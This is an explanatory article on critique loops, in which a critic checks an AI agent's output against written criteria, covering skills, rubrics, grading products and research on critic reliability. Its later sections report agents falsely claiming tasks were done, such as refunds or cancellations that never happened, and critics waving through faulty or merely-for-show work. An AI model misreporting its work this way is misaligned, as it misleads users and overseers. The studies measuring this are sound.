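# Critique loops that check AI agents' outputs against explicit criteria

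## What is a loop that checks output against written criteria?

A critique loop is a way of running an AI agent in which one component produces work, another checks it against written requirements, and the first revises it until it passes or reaches the limit on attempts. An AI agent here is a large language model connected to software that lets it read files, run code and save documents over many steps without a person directing each one.

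Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices*, a guide for people who write instructions for the company's Claude models, gives an example in which an agent drafts a document according to a style guide. The agent then uses a checklist to check whether the terminology is consistent, the examples follow the standard format, and all required sections are present. If it finds a fault, it notes the section, revises the text, and goes through the checklist again. It may finish only when the draft meets every item. The same model writes the draft and checks it against the guide, without a separate checking program.

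Developers use different names for the parts of these loops. The *actor*, also called the generator, writer or optimizer, is the model or agent that produces and revises the output. The *critic*, often called an evaluator, grader or judge, compares the output with the requirements and returns a verdict. It can be a second model, the same model under different instructions, or an ordinary program. A *criterion* is one written requirement that an output meets, fails, or meets to a stated degree. The *rubric* is the full set of criteria for one kind of output, with any weights and thresholds. A *round* is a draft or revision followed by a verdict. The *harness* is the software around the model that runs its tools, passes messages and controls when the model stops. In the style-guide example, Claude is both actor and critic, and the rubric has three criteria.

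The procedure is stored in a *skill*, a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. The folder must contain a file named SKILL.md. At startup the agent sees only the skill's name and description, and it reads the instructions once it activates the skill (*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable*, 2026). Loading a skill does not change the model's parameters, but *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) lists the agent's tests and its decision to stop among the things a loaded skill can influence. Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, notes that the format leaves the contents of the instructions entirely to the skill's author, so a skill contains criteria only if its author includes them.

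### The general algorithm

Most critique loops are variations on six lines:

```
draft = actor(task)
for round = 1 to max_rounds:
    verdicts = [critic(draft, criterion) for criterion in rubric]
    if combine(verdicts) == PASS: return draft, "passed"
    if round == max_rounds: return draft, "not passed"
    draft = actor(task, draft, feedback(verdicts))
```

The function `combine` can be defined in several ways. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes a weighted score that must reach a threshold, a rule that every check must pass, and mixtures of the two. The style-guide skill requires every check to pass. Under a weighted score, good marks on several criteria can outweigh a failure on another, so it is a poor choice if the user cannot tolerate that failure.

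Without a cap on the number of rounds, the loop may never end, because the critic may always find something else to improve. The sample code in Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) has no cap and stops only when the critic returns the word PASS. Otherwise, it gives the actor all its earlier attempts and the latest feedback. The sample task is to program a stack (a list from which the last item added is removed first) that can also report its smallest element, with every operation taking constant time. The critic's instructions list correctness, time complexity, and "style and best practices" as criteria, and allow a pass only if the critic has no further suggestions. In the published run, the critic rated the first draft's core algorithm correct and efficient but did not return PASS. Its feedback called for raising errors on an empty stack, documenting each method, handling invalid input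 types, and adding a return-type annotation that the draft already had.

Later products do limit the number of rounds. In May 2026 Anthropic launched Outcomes, a feature in which a developer supplies a rubric and a separate grader checks each draft against it. Outcomes allows three rounds by default and twenty at most, according to Sangle's *Claude Managed Agents Outcomes*. A draft that has used up its rounds may look as finished as one that passed, so the pseudocode returns a label along with the draft.

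### Evaluation and free self-reflection

Evaluation is easy to confuse with a critique loop. Anthropic defines an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output to measure success. The grader may use the same rubric as a critic, and even the same model. But developers use the score to compare versions of an agent or to decide whether to adopt a new model. The agent never sees the score and doesn't revise the graded output.

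An evaluation usually covers many tasks with several attempts at each, so random grading errors partly cancel out in the average. A loop checks one output that somebody is waiting for, so an error affects that output directly. If the critic accepts an output that fails the requirement (a *false pass*), that person receives faulty output. If the critic rejects an output that meets the requirement (a *false fail*), the actor has to change something that was right.

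The other related method is free self-reflection, in which a model reviews its own work and tries to improve it without a written standard to check against. (Self-Refine, a method from 2023, falls between this and checking against written criteria, since the model critiques and rewrites its own text under whatever constraints the task supplies.) *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tests the effects of the standard and the reflection separately. Its coding agent writes its own tests, runs them, explains any failure in words and tries again. On fifty hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and GPT-4 with the full method solved 68%. When the researchers removed the tests and kept the reflection, the agent solved 52%. They attribute the drop to the agent being unable to tell whether its program already worked, so it kept editing through every round and introduced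 errors. When they kept the tests and removed the verbal explanation, the agent solved 60%, the same as GPT-4 alone.

So on these problems the agent needed both a standard and an explanation of how it had missed that standard. But there were only fifty problems, so a difference of eight percentage points is four problems, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The result is better evidence for the mechanism, in which an agent spoils finished work because it cannot recognise that the work is finished, than for the size of the effect.

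### Where the idea comes from

The words *actor* and *critic* come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes a system that learned to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart. One element chose the pushes, and another, the "adaptive critic element", evaluated them. *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* (Barto, Sutton and Watkins) explains that the system needed a critic because its only information from outside was a failure signal when the pole tipped too far or the cart hit the end of the track. By then the system had made many pushes, and the signal did not show which of them had caused the failure.

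The critic filled the gap by learning to predict. For each state $x$ of the cart and pole it kept an estimate $V(x)$ of the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. After each step it compared its old estimate with what it now knew, in a calculation of roughly this form:

$$\delta = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward just received, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. A positive $\delta$ means the outcome was better than the critic predicted. The critic used $\delta$ to correct its estimates, and the actor adjusted its choices to suit those estimates, so the learner had frequent numerical feedback even when rewards were rare. Barto (1995) points out in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* that such feedback rates an action without indicating what the learner should have done instead, so the learner has to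 find improvements by trying alternatives.

Like the 1983 system, critique loops for language models separate producing from judging and return the judgement to the producer. The critic no longer predicts rewards but compares a draft with criteria written beforehand. Most versions also drop the learning, so neither the critic's parameters nor the actor's change while the loop runs. A language-model critic can return sentences that name a fault and a remedy instead of a number, which spares the actor much of the trial and error. However, the 1983 critic corrected its estimates against the rewards it received, while nothing in the basic loop corrects a language model that misreads a criterion.

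*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the written standard. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to train a model to be harmless without having people label harmful answers. They gave a model trained only for helpfulness a prompt designed to provoke a bad answer, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model complied. They then used a fixed instruction to have it critique its answer by identifying ways in which it was harmful, unethical or illegal, and another to have it rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The revised answer advised against the break-in. The researchers ran four such rounds for each of 182,831 prompts, each time drawing one of sixteen written principles at random, and then trained a model on the revisions.

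Unlike in the general algorithm, the critic in this procedure returned no verdict, and the process ran for four rounds whether or not the answer was already acceptable. That does little harm when the purpose is to collect training data. The results also make it unclear how much the critiques helped. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, and that large models did nearly as well when they rewrote the answer directly, without a critique. The rewriting instruction already named what to remove, which seems to have been most of what a capable model needed.

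*Reflexion*, published the following year, used the loop to do the task itself rather than to prepare training data. Shinn and colleagues combined an actor, an evaluator that scores each attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns the score and the record of the attempt into written advice. The advice goes into a small memory, usually of one to three entries, which the actor reads before its next try. The loop runs until the evaluator accepts an attempt, and the criteria for acceptance depend on the task. For a simulated household, the researchers wrote a rule that flagged an attempt as failing if the agent repeated an action with the same response more than three times or took more than thirty actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. For code, the evaluator was a set of up to six tests that the model wrote itself, and the score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short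 Python problems, rose from 80% for GPT-4 alone to 91%.

Not all of that applies to ordinary use, because in the question-answering experiments the evaluator compared each attempt with the known correct answer, which a working agent does not have. On a simulated shopping site, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. A weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without the method.

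The pattern got its most common name in December 2024, when Anthropic's *Building effective agents* described an "evaluator-optimizer" workflow: one model call generates a response and another evaluates it and gives feedback, in a loop. The post recommends the workflow when evaluation criteria are clear and repeated refinement adds measurable value. Two signs that a task is suitable are that a person's feedback demonstrably improves the model's responses and that the model can provide that kind of feedback itself. One of the post's examples is literary translation, where an evaluator might catch nuances that the translator missed. This example fits the two signs well enough, but it fits the requirement for clear criteria less well because nuance is hard to capture in a written criterion.

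Other companies describe the same design, including Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in *Workflow for evaluators and reflect-refine loops*. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists the evaluator-optimizer among the three patterns the company sees most often in production. Anthropic's *Outcomes*, a guide to the 2026 feature, gives a practical reason to write the standard down: people could have written most of the feedback they give over several rounds of manual review before the agent started.

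### Explicitness and completeness

The value of a pass depends on how explicit and how complete the criteria are. A criterion is *explicit* to the extent that its wording leads competent checkers to the same verdict on the same output. Anthropic proposes a test of this kind for evaluation tasks, in which two experts in the field should independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. The rubric as a whole is *complete* to the extent that meeting every criterion ensures that the output serves its purpose.

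A rubric can have one property without the other. The style-guide checklist's item on required sections is explicit if the guide lists the sections by name, because any two readers will then agree on whether a document contains them. Yet a document can have every section, consistent terminology and correctly formatted examples and still give the reader wrong instructions, because none of those three items concerns whether the content is true. "Style and best practices", from the stack example, covers much of what matters in code, but two experienced programmers could easily disagree about whether a draft satisfies it.

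*Reflexion* measures how often wrong programs pass an incomplete set of tests. A unit test is about as explicit as a criterion gets. It is normally a *deterministic check*, meaning that ordinary code runs it and gives the same verdict each time on the same output. Of the programs that passed all the agent's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval in Python and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, another set of Python problems. GPT-4 alone did about equally well on both sets, but on MBPP the loop lowered its score slightly, from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to these false passes, because the agent submitted a wrong program without further revision once it had passed every test.

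## How is the loop built into an agent's skills?

The general algorithm leaves the skill's author to decide where to keep the criteria, what the critic may look at, what form its verdict takes, what feedback the actor receives, and when the loop stops. Anthropic's guide for skill authors contains two short examples that differ in these choices.

In the style-guide skill, SKILL.md holds the three checklist items and a separate file, STYLE_GUIDE.md, holds the rules behind them. The model reads both files and checks its draft against them. The other example is a skill for editing Word documents, which store their text as XML, a format that uses tags to mark each part of a document. The model edits the XML and immediately runs the script validate.py. If the script reports an error, the model reads the message, fixes the XML and runs the script again. Once the XML passes, the model rebuilds the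 document and tests it.

One skill can use both forms. Its folder might look like this:

```
editing-reports/
    SKILL.md              the steps of the loop and the rule for stopping
    STYLE_GUIDE.md        criteria that the model reads
    scripts/validate.py   criteria that the model runs as a program
```

### Who reads the criteria

The actor in the style-guide skill reads the criteria before it drafts, so it can try to meet them, and again when it acts as critic. The Word skill's criteria are written as code in a script. The agent runs the script without loading it into its context (the text a model can take into account at one time), and the model sees only the output, so the actor learns about a rule only after breaking it. This keeps the context short and means the model can't misread a rule, but a list of the rules might have prevented some of the failed first attempts.

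A criterion in a text file has no effect unless the model opens the file and reads that far. Anthropic's guide warns that Claude may preview only part of a file, such as the first hundred lines, when it reaches that file through another reference file. It recommends linking every reference file directly from SKILL.md and starting any file longer than a hundred lines with a table of contents. An author who puts a strict requirement at the bottom of a long checklist, two links away from SKILL.md, can't be sure that the critic has seen it.

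### What the critic can look at

A critic can check more if a skill lets it inspect the system as well as the finished output. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026), a post about the skills that the company's engineers use with its coding agent, gives examples. One skill operates a web browser to go through sign-up, email confirmation and the welcome pages, and tests the state of the system after each step. Another pays with test card numbers and then checks that the invoice has reached the right state. The post also gives a sample warning to include in a skill: a test server returns the success code even when it has not processed the payment notice, so the agent must look in a table of payment events instead.

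The tools a skill allows also limit what the loop can check. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) includes a sample skill for checking error logs, the records that a program keeps of its failures. Each record must include the failed request's ID and leave out the request's contents, which might be private. The skill lets Claude read, search and edit files, so Claude can find and correct a bad line, but it can't run the program to see what the program records.

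A critic can also check a plan before there is any output. In the authoring guide's example, an agent has to update fifty fields in a PDF form from a spreadsheet. The agent first writes its intended changes to a file, and a script checks that file for errors such as nonexistent fields or conflicting values. The agent fills in the form only after this check. Anthropic recommends this for large batches and for changes that destroy data, where a check on the finished result could come too late.

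### A definition of done and a structured verdict

OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* uses a skill called setup-demo-app, written for the company's coding agent, Codex. The skill creates a small web application from standard parts. It ends with a "definition of done" that lists explicit criteria: the development server starts, a file named package.json exists, and two named component files exist.

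Codex can log its run with one event per line, and OpenAI's sample program runs deterministic checks on that log. The program searches the log for `npm install`, the command that downloads the libraries the application needs, and looks in the project folder for package.json. A log lets a checker test how the agent worked as well as what it produced. For example, OpenAI suggests counting the commands to catch an agent that keeps repeating itself.

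Both checks are fast and easy to debug, but the one for `npm install` passes as soon as the agent starts the command, even if the installation fails halfway. Neither check tests whether the server starts, although that is the item in the definition of done closest to what a user wants. OpenAI lists that test among later additions and advises using it selectively because it takes time.

For conventions that are hard to test with code, OpenAI runs Codex again to inspect the project without changing it. The second run must answer in a fixed format, which software can read and compare across runs. A verdict could look like this:

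```
{ "overall_pass": false,
  "score": 75,
  "checks": [
    { "id": "structure", "pass": true,  "notes": "Both components present" },
    { "id": "style",     "pass": false, "notes": "Card.tsx uses a CSS module" } ] }
```

The format guarantees that every field is present, but not that the fields are consistent. The same object would still be valid with `overall_pass` set to true, even though one check has failed. A careful developer would have the harness calculate the overall result from the individual checks and ignore the model's summary.

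When criteria are kept in two places, the copies can differ, as they do in this example. The skill prohibits Codex from using extra libraries for the user interface, but the instructions for the style check omit that rule, so an application with an unwanted library could pass all four style checks. Having the skill and the checker use the same file would prevent this mismatch.

OpenAI's procedure evaluates the skill. A developer runs the skill on ten to twenty prompts, including some that should not trigger it, compares the scores of different versions, and edits SKILL.md. Codex never receives the verdict and does not revise the application. To turn the procedure into a critique loop, the harness would have to send Codex the notes on each failed check and then run the checks again.

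### Combining the verdicts

Suppose the critic has returned a verdict $v_i$ on each of $n$ criteria, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A weighted rule gives each criterion a weight $w_i$ and passes the draft if

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i} \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.8. With seven equally weighted criteria, a draft that meets six scores 0.86 and passes, while a draft that meets five scores 0.71 and goes back. A mixed rule applies the threshold to most criteria but still demands a pass on the few that matter most.

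When a draft must pass every criterion, false fails become more common as the rubric grows. If the critic wrongly rejects each criterion independently with probability $f$, it rejects a perfect draft with probability $1-(1-f)^n$, where $n$ is the number of criteria. With an error rate of 2%, that is about 13% for seven criteria and about 40% for twenty-five. Real errors probably aren't independent, but adding criteria still makes false fails more common, which supports OpenAI's advice to keep the list short and limited to checks that the output must pass.

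### Feedback and stopping

The critic's message has to specify what the actor should change. Anthropic's example for scripts is an error message which reports that the field signature_date does not exist and lists the fields that do, including signature_date_signed. The actor can then correct the name at once, whereas with only "validation failed" it would have to guess what to change.

A language-model critic needs instructions about feedback too. In a worked example for Outcomes, Anthropic recommends a one-line tally followed by a bullet for each failure that gives the fault and the remedy. It also recommends listing what the critic should ignore, because otherwise the critic raises trivial style points and problems that predate the task. If repeated runs reach the cap with the same kind of complaint, the actor cannot act on the feedback, and more rounds will only cost more money.

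The two skills in the authoring guide let the model proceed only when the check passes, and neither limits the number of rounds. A review skill in Anthropic's post about Claude Code has a looser rule for stopping. It starts a second agent that has not seen the work before to criticise the code, applies fixes, and repeats until the model judges that only nitpicks remain.

In all three skills, the stopping rule is a sentence in an instruction file, which the model might not follow. Harness code can enforce a rule more firmly. Claude Code supports hooks, pieces of code that run at fixed points, such as just before the model uses a tool. The post's examples block edits outside a chosen folder and commands that delete data. A hook could similarly block publication until the output passes a validator.

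### Four places to run the check

Anthropic's July 2026 post distinguishes four placements, which differ mainly in what sets off the check.

A developer invokes a *standalone* check by name once the work exists. This suits checks that many kinds of work need occasionally, such as a security scan or an accessibility audit of a page. But someone has to remember to run it each time. Anthropic suggests that a developer who runs the check after every change should move it somewhere more permanent.

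An *embedded* check is part of the skill that produces the work. In the post's example, a skill creates a web page component, and one added sentence tells Claude to run eslint, a program that finds faults in JavaScript code, and fix any errors before reporting that it has finished. The developer no longer has to remember to request the check, but this works only with skills the developer can edit. An update would overwrite the added sentence in a skill that came with a plugin. The post also recommends trying the skill on a new task to confirm that the check runs, because Claude may skip it.

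With *chaining*, one skill calls another when it finishes. Members of the Claude Code team use a sequence that looks for bugs, simplifies the code, confirms that the program works and, if the change affected what users see, compares it with written design guidelines. Chaining also works for skills that nobody can edit, because a small wrapper skill can call the original and then the one that checks its output. Chaining uses more tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) and makes the steps harder to run separately.

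According to Anthropic's June post, skills have no built-in way to declare that they depend on each other, but the model will invoke a skill mentioned by name if that skill is installed. The wrapper therefore relies on the checking skill being installed and on the model following the instruction to invoke it, so Anthropic's description of chaining as turning a habit into a contract is a little strong.

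The last placement runs the same checks on *every pull request*, the step where a programmer proposes a change to shared code, so the checks run even if the author forgets them. Every adjustment to the checks then affects the whole team, so Anthropic advises waiting until the chain has stopped changing. A false fail also does more harm here, because it holds up colleagues who did not write the criterion and may not know why it exists.

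### How Outcomes works

Outcomes puts the loop in the harness rather than in the skill. It is a beta feature of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for developers. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a developer sends a description of the work, a rubric and, optionally, a limit on the number of rounds. The actor works from the description, and the grader checks the output against the rubric.

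After each draft the harness starts a new grader. It has the same model and tools as the actor but a separate context, so it sees the output and the rubric without the actor's reasoning. It scores each criterion independently and returns an explanation, which the harness passes to the actor. Developers can read the explanation but not the reasoning that led to it. Each evaluation ends with one of five results:

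| Result | When it occurs | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| `satisfied` | The output meets the rubric | The session goes idle |
| `needs_revision` | The output falls short and rounds remain | The actor revises |
| `max_iterations_reached` | The rounds have run out | The actor gets one closing turn, with no further grading |
| `failed` | The rubric does not fit the output | The session goes idle |
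| `interrupted` | Someone stops the work | The developer can set a new outcome |

The loop ends with `failed` when, for example, the description asks for an answer in the conversation but the rubric grades a file. The name is misleading, since it does not mean that the work was poor. A draft that never met the criteria ends with `max_iterations_reached` instead.

### One run from start to finish

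Anthropic published the log of a run from 6 May 2026 in which an agent wrote a one-page brief on the economics of public fast charging for electric cars in the United States. The task named seven topics. The actor could cite at most six sources and had to copy a short quotation from each.

The rubric was much more specific than the task. The task called for "demand charges", the fees that a power company bases on a customer's peak use, and the rubric required a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. The task also called for the economics of a named operator, for which the rubric required the net profit or loss from a charging company's most recent annual or quarterly report (a 10-K or 10-Q), cited to the filing itself on sec.gov, the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For each of six citations, the grader also had to open the page, find the exact quotation and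 decide whether it supported the claim. Together with the seven topics, that made twenty-five verdicts. The loop could run for at most five rounds.

The first draft met five of the seven coverage items. It discussed demand charges without giving a figure, and it took the quarterly loss of EVgo, a charging company, from a news site. The grader noted the missing figure in its explanation and also supplied one, $20 per kilowatt, from a footnote in one of the cited sources, an article by the consultancy McKinsey. The next draft used that figure.

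The second draft met six items. It gave EVgo's loss for 2024 as $126.7 million and cited an earnings press release on sec.gov, which the company had filed as an exhibit. The rubric ruled out press releases, so the grader sent the brief back. A rule that weighted the items equally and set a threshold of 80% would have accepted this draft. The third draft cited a different page on sec.gov, and the grader returned `satisfied` after 12 minutes and 56 seconds.

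Anthropic singles out the grader's rejection of the press release as the step to study, because a less exact rubric would have ended the loop with a worse brief. The grader made a distinction that a hurried human editor could easily miss. But the second and third drafts both gave the loss as $126.7 million, so the extra round improved the source of the figure without changing the figure itself.

The final pass is also less secure than the walkthrough suggests. In the walkthrough, the actor found EVgo's 10-K, but the address in the log is for a data page that displays one financial table from that filing. This discrepancy is small, because the table does belong to the 10-K and the grader's explanation names the page. The quotation from the page is a bigger problem. The rubric required the quoted passage to support the claim, which was about a $126.7 million loss, but the quotation contains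 only the table's title and column dates. The grader still reported that all six quotations supported their claims.

The rubric also required the *most recent* report, and the brief's figure was accurate but a year out of date. Two months before the run, EVgo (2026) had announced a net loss of $95.4 million for 2025, compared with $126.7 million for 2024. EVgo's *Form 10-K* for 2025 gives the number of shares as of 20 February 2026, so the company had almost certainly filed it by May. The grader didn't mention the age of the figure in any of its three explanations, although the first draft's figure, from early 2024, was even older. The grader could identify the type of document from the page it had, but to check recency it would have had to search for a newer filing, and the rubric didn't include an instruction to do that.

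The $20 figure also passed with little checking. The search for exact quotations didn't test it because none of the six quotations contains it, and the coverage item required only that the brief state a figure.

This is one run, chosen by the company that sells the feature, so it cannot show how often such errors occur. The loop worked as designed, with clear feedback and sensible revisions, but the grader still passed a brief that broke at least one of its criteria and probably two.

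### Critics that learn from outcomes

The critics described so far are scripts or models that follow instructions, and nothing trains the models to criticise better. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a critic in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*. Like the critic of 1983, which learned to predict future rewards, theirs learns to make predictions, but it writes them in sentences. Before an agent's action takes effect, the critic predicts what will follow, judges without a written rubric whether the action is the best available and, if it is not, suggests an improvement.

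As in 1983, the critic learns by comparing its prediction with what it knows one step later, this time in text. Let $s_t$ be the conversation so far, $a_t$ the agent's action, $r_t$ the reward and $s_{t+1}$ the situation one step later. The model $M$ writes a description $d_{t+1}$ of what will probably happen from that point on. A further prompt, $B$, then has the model merge the observed step with this prediction, giving more weight to the observed step:

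$$d_t^{\text{target}} = B(r_t,\; s_{t+1},\; d_{t+1}), \qquad d_{t+1} \sim M(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})$$

Training teaches the critic to produce descriptions like this target from $s_t$ and $a_t$ alone, so it learns to predict consequences that it could previously recognise only after the next step. The model also rewrites the actor's action in light of the critique, and the actor is trained to choose the rewritten action straight away. One model plays every part under different prompts. The loop produces training data, as it did in *Constitutional AI*, and the aim is for the actor to choose the right action without a critique.

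In one customer-service example, a customer wants to exchange several items, but the shop's rules allow the agent to modify an order only once. The agent is about to change the first item, and a check of that exchange alone would find nothing wrong. The critic predicts that this change will succeed but that the next one will fail because the order will no longer be open to changes. The agent instead asks the customer whether anything else needs changing first.

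Hong and colleagues tested the method on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. An agent scores a point only if it leaves the shop's database correct and breaks no rules. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method solved 42% of the retail tasks, compared with 32% for the better of two standard reinforcement-learning methods and 25% for a method that used critiques from an untrained critic. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the corresponding scores were 56%, 52% and 44%. The paper reports a 30% improvement over standard training, which matches the smaller model's results, but the larger model's relative gain was about 8%. On mathematics problems, where the agent acts only once and the critic has no later steps to predict, the method did not come first with either model.

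The researchers also tested the critic separately. They had another model turn each critique into a probability of success and measured how much of the variation in actual results these probabilities explained. Training raised the figure from 18% to 33% on retail tasks. The improvement carried over to airline tasks, which the critic had not trained on, where the figure rose from 14% to 26%. A conventional critic that returned only a number explained more, 41% on retail and 28% on airline tasks, but it could not suggest a better action.

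In every training run, the model eventually became so bad at following the prompts for merging and rewriting that its score fell to zero, so the researchers stopped before that point. They also found a way to prevent the collapse, but training for longer brought no significant benefit. Training took up to 48 hours on 64 processors for each benchmark.

The method also needs a reliable reward, because the reward now sets the standard for good work. The retail training set had 2,500 scenarios, and at the end of each one a program could compare the database with the right answer. An author who wants documents to follow a house style rarely has anything comparable, so a prompted critic with a written rubric is much easier to set up for that kind of skill.

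## What does the critic catch, what does it miss, and how far can a pass be trusted?

In March 2026 Anthropic described a system in which agents built whole applications from prompts of a few sentences. One prompt was for a program for making retro video games, and another was for a digital audio workstation, which musicians use to compose, record and mix songs.

Three agents shared the work on the game maker. A planner turned the prompt into a specification with sixteen features, an actor wrote the code in ten stages, and a critic tested each stage. Before each stage, the actor proposed what it would build and how the critic could verify it, and the two revised the proposal until they agreed on a contract. The contract for the third stage, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. The critic operated the application with Playwright, software that lets a program click and type in a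 web browser, and tested the server and the database. It then scored the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score was below the threshold, the work went back to the actor with detailed feedback.

Many of the faults the critic caught would not have shown in a screenshot. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, another writer's summary of the post, reproduces two findings from the game maker. A rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only at the start and end of a drag, because nothing triggered the function that filled the rest. Users also could not reorder animation frames, because the server treated the word "reorder" as a frame number.

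For the music workstation, Anthropic used a newer model and ran the critic only at the end of the build. The critic found that several central features were only for show. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, the instruments had no control panels, and the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

The critic missed small layout faults, awkward interactions, and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly. When Anthropic's engineer tried the finished game maker, the character overlapped the platform it landed on, and a wall in one level was too high to jump. The interface also didn't show new users that they should create characters before filling a level. The critic was little help with musical taste, because Claude can't hear.

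Even this performance took several rounds of tuning. Early versions of the critic tested superficially, and sometimes found a real problem but then dismissed it and approved the work. The engineer read the critic's logs, looked for verdicts they disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions.

A single agent given the same game-maker prompt cost less than a twentieth as much as the larger system, but the characters in its game did not respond to input, so nobody could play it. That larger system also had a planner, and Anthropic compared only one run of each, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the critic alone. Nobody listed all the faults in either application, so the share that the critic missed is unknown.

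### Reading the output and running it

A critic can find some faults by reading the finished output, such as a missing section or an inconsistent term. It has to run the output to find others, such as a record button that looks normal but doesn't work. A fault in how the agent worked, such as a skipped safety check, may not show in the output.

*WebTestBench* (2026) measures how well models find defects by running web applications, using the same browser tool as Anthropic's critic. Most of the models found no more than a quarter of the real defects. GPT-5.1, now an old model, found 33.3%, but only 25.8% of the defects it reported were real. MiMo-V2-Flash found fewer of the defects (24.6%), but more of its reports were correct (34.8%). In some of the false reports, models had mistaken ordinary page updates for failures.

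The models also left out many of the necessary tests. A contract like the one for the level editor might help, since it gives the critic a list to work through, but it won't help with faults that neither agent thought to list.

Sometimes an agent's output is a claim about another system. A customer-service agent may report that it has issued a refund when the shop's database has no record of one. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this false success and looks for it in 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those they claimed in their last message that the task was done. False success made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can independently check the system's state.

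Advani gave five models transcripts of agent runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a critic rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success, so guessing scores 0.5. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The critics relied heavily on tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, whatever had happened in the run.

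A simple statistical classifier trained on the words in the transcripts scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It only detects words that tend to accompany false claims and, like the critics, can't verify that a refund exists, so Advani recommends using such classifiers to choose which runs to examine more closely. The critics included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may well do better. But all the critics had to infer the state of the database from a transcript, whereas a critic with permission to query the database could check it directly.

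### Faults in the process

An agent that works from skills can reach an acceptable result even after choosing the wrong skill or skipping half of the right one. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) scored agents' use of skills separately from the final result. Each task came with the skills it required, two unrelated skills, and three that looked relevant but did not apply. A program checked the final output, and a model used a rubric to check the record of the run for whether the agent chose the right skills, followed their key steps, did the steps in the right order, and made the prescribed checks before finishing.

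The score for following a skill was

$$s_{\text{fol}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k\, m_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of step $k$ and $c_k$ is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how fully the agent completed the step. The last factor, $m_k$, is 1 if the record contains evidence of the step and 0 if it does not. An agent that merely reports having validated a file therefore gets no credit for it.

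With only the right skills available, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the final check on 72% of tasks and scored 98% for choosing skills. After Zhu and colleagues added the five distracting skills, it still passed on 70% of tasks, but its score for choosing skills fell to 78%. A critic that saw only final results would have seen just the two-point drop. Opus 4.7 declined on both measures, from 88% to 80% on the final check and from 100% to 90% on choosing skills.

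These averages don't show how many of the *passing* runs had a faulty process, but a training experiment offers indirect evidence. Zhu and colleagues trained two small models on every run that had passed the final check, and success rates barely changed, from 8% to 6% for the smaller model and from 14% to 18% for the larger. When they trained only on passing runs that also scored at least 0.95 on the process rubric, the models reached 24% and 32%. All the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests about fifty test tasks, so the drop from 8% to 6% is probably a single task. The gap between 6% and 24% is much harder to attribute to chance and suggests that many passing runs were poor examples of how to use a skill.

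The first version of the process rubric was also incomplete, covering 72% of the points that human annotators considered essential. Another model then proposed small changes based on real runs, and the system accepted a change only if it improved the rubric on a separate set of runs. Coverage rose to 84%.

### Critics tested on planted faults

To find out what a critic misses, researchers need to know where the faults are, and the simplest way is to plant them. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk where a scripted agent handles refund requests correctly, then altered one step at a time.

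Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's reply unchanged. One of these was a refund paid without the required eligibility check. A critic that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the kind of fault. That looks like partial success, but the critic flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, because the text it read was identical. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

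$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{correct original})$$

For these faults, $\Delta$ was 0. When the same model received every step with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones, so $\Delta$ was 1.

The same step-checking critic hardly checked the reply. Mohammadi added invented promises to some replies, and the critic flagged only 18% of them. In one case the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The critic judged all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It caught one invented sentence, about a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts between them.

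Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In 60 further runs, a language model played the support agent, and a rule checker found faults in 13. The step-checking critic flagged six of those. In the seven it missed, the agent had stopped early and sent a reply that sounded as if the problem was solved, much like Advani's false successes. The critic was a 14-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. An even smaller model flagged 397 of 400 runs, whether or not they were correct.

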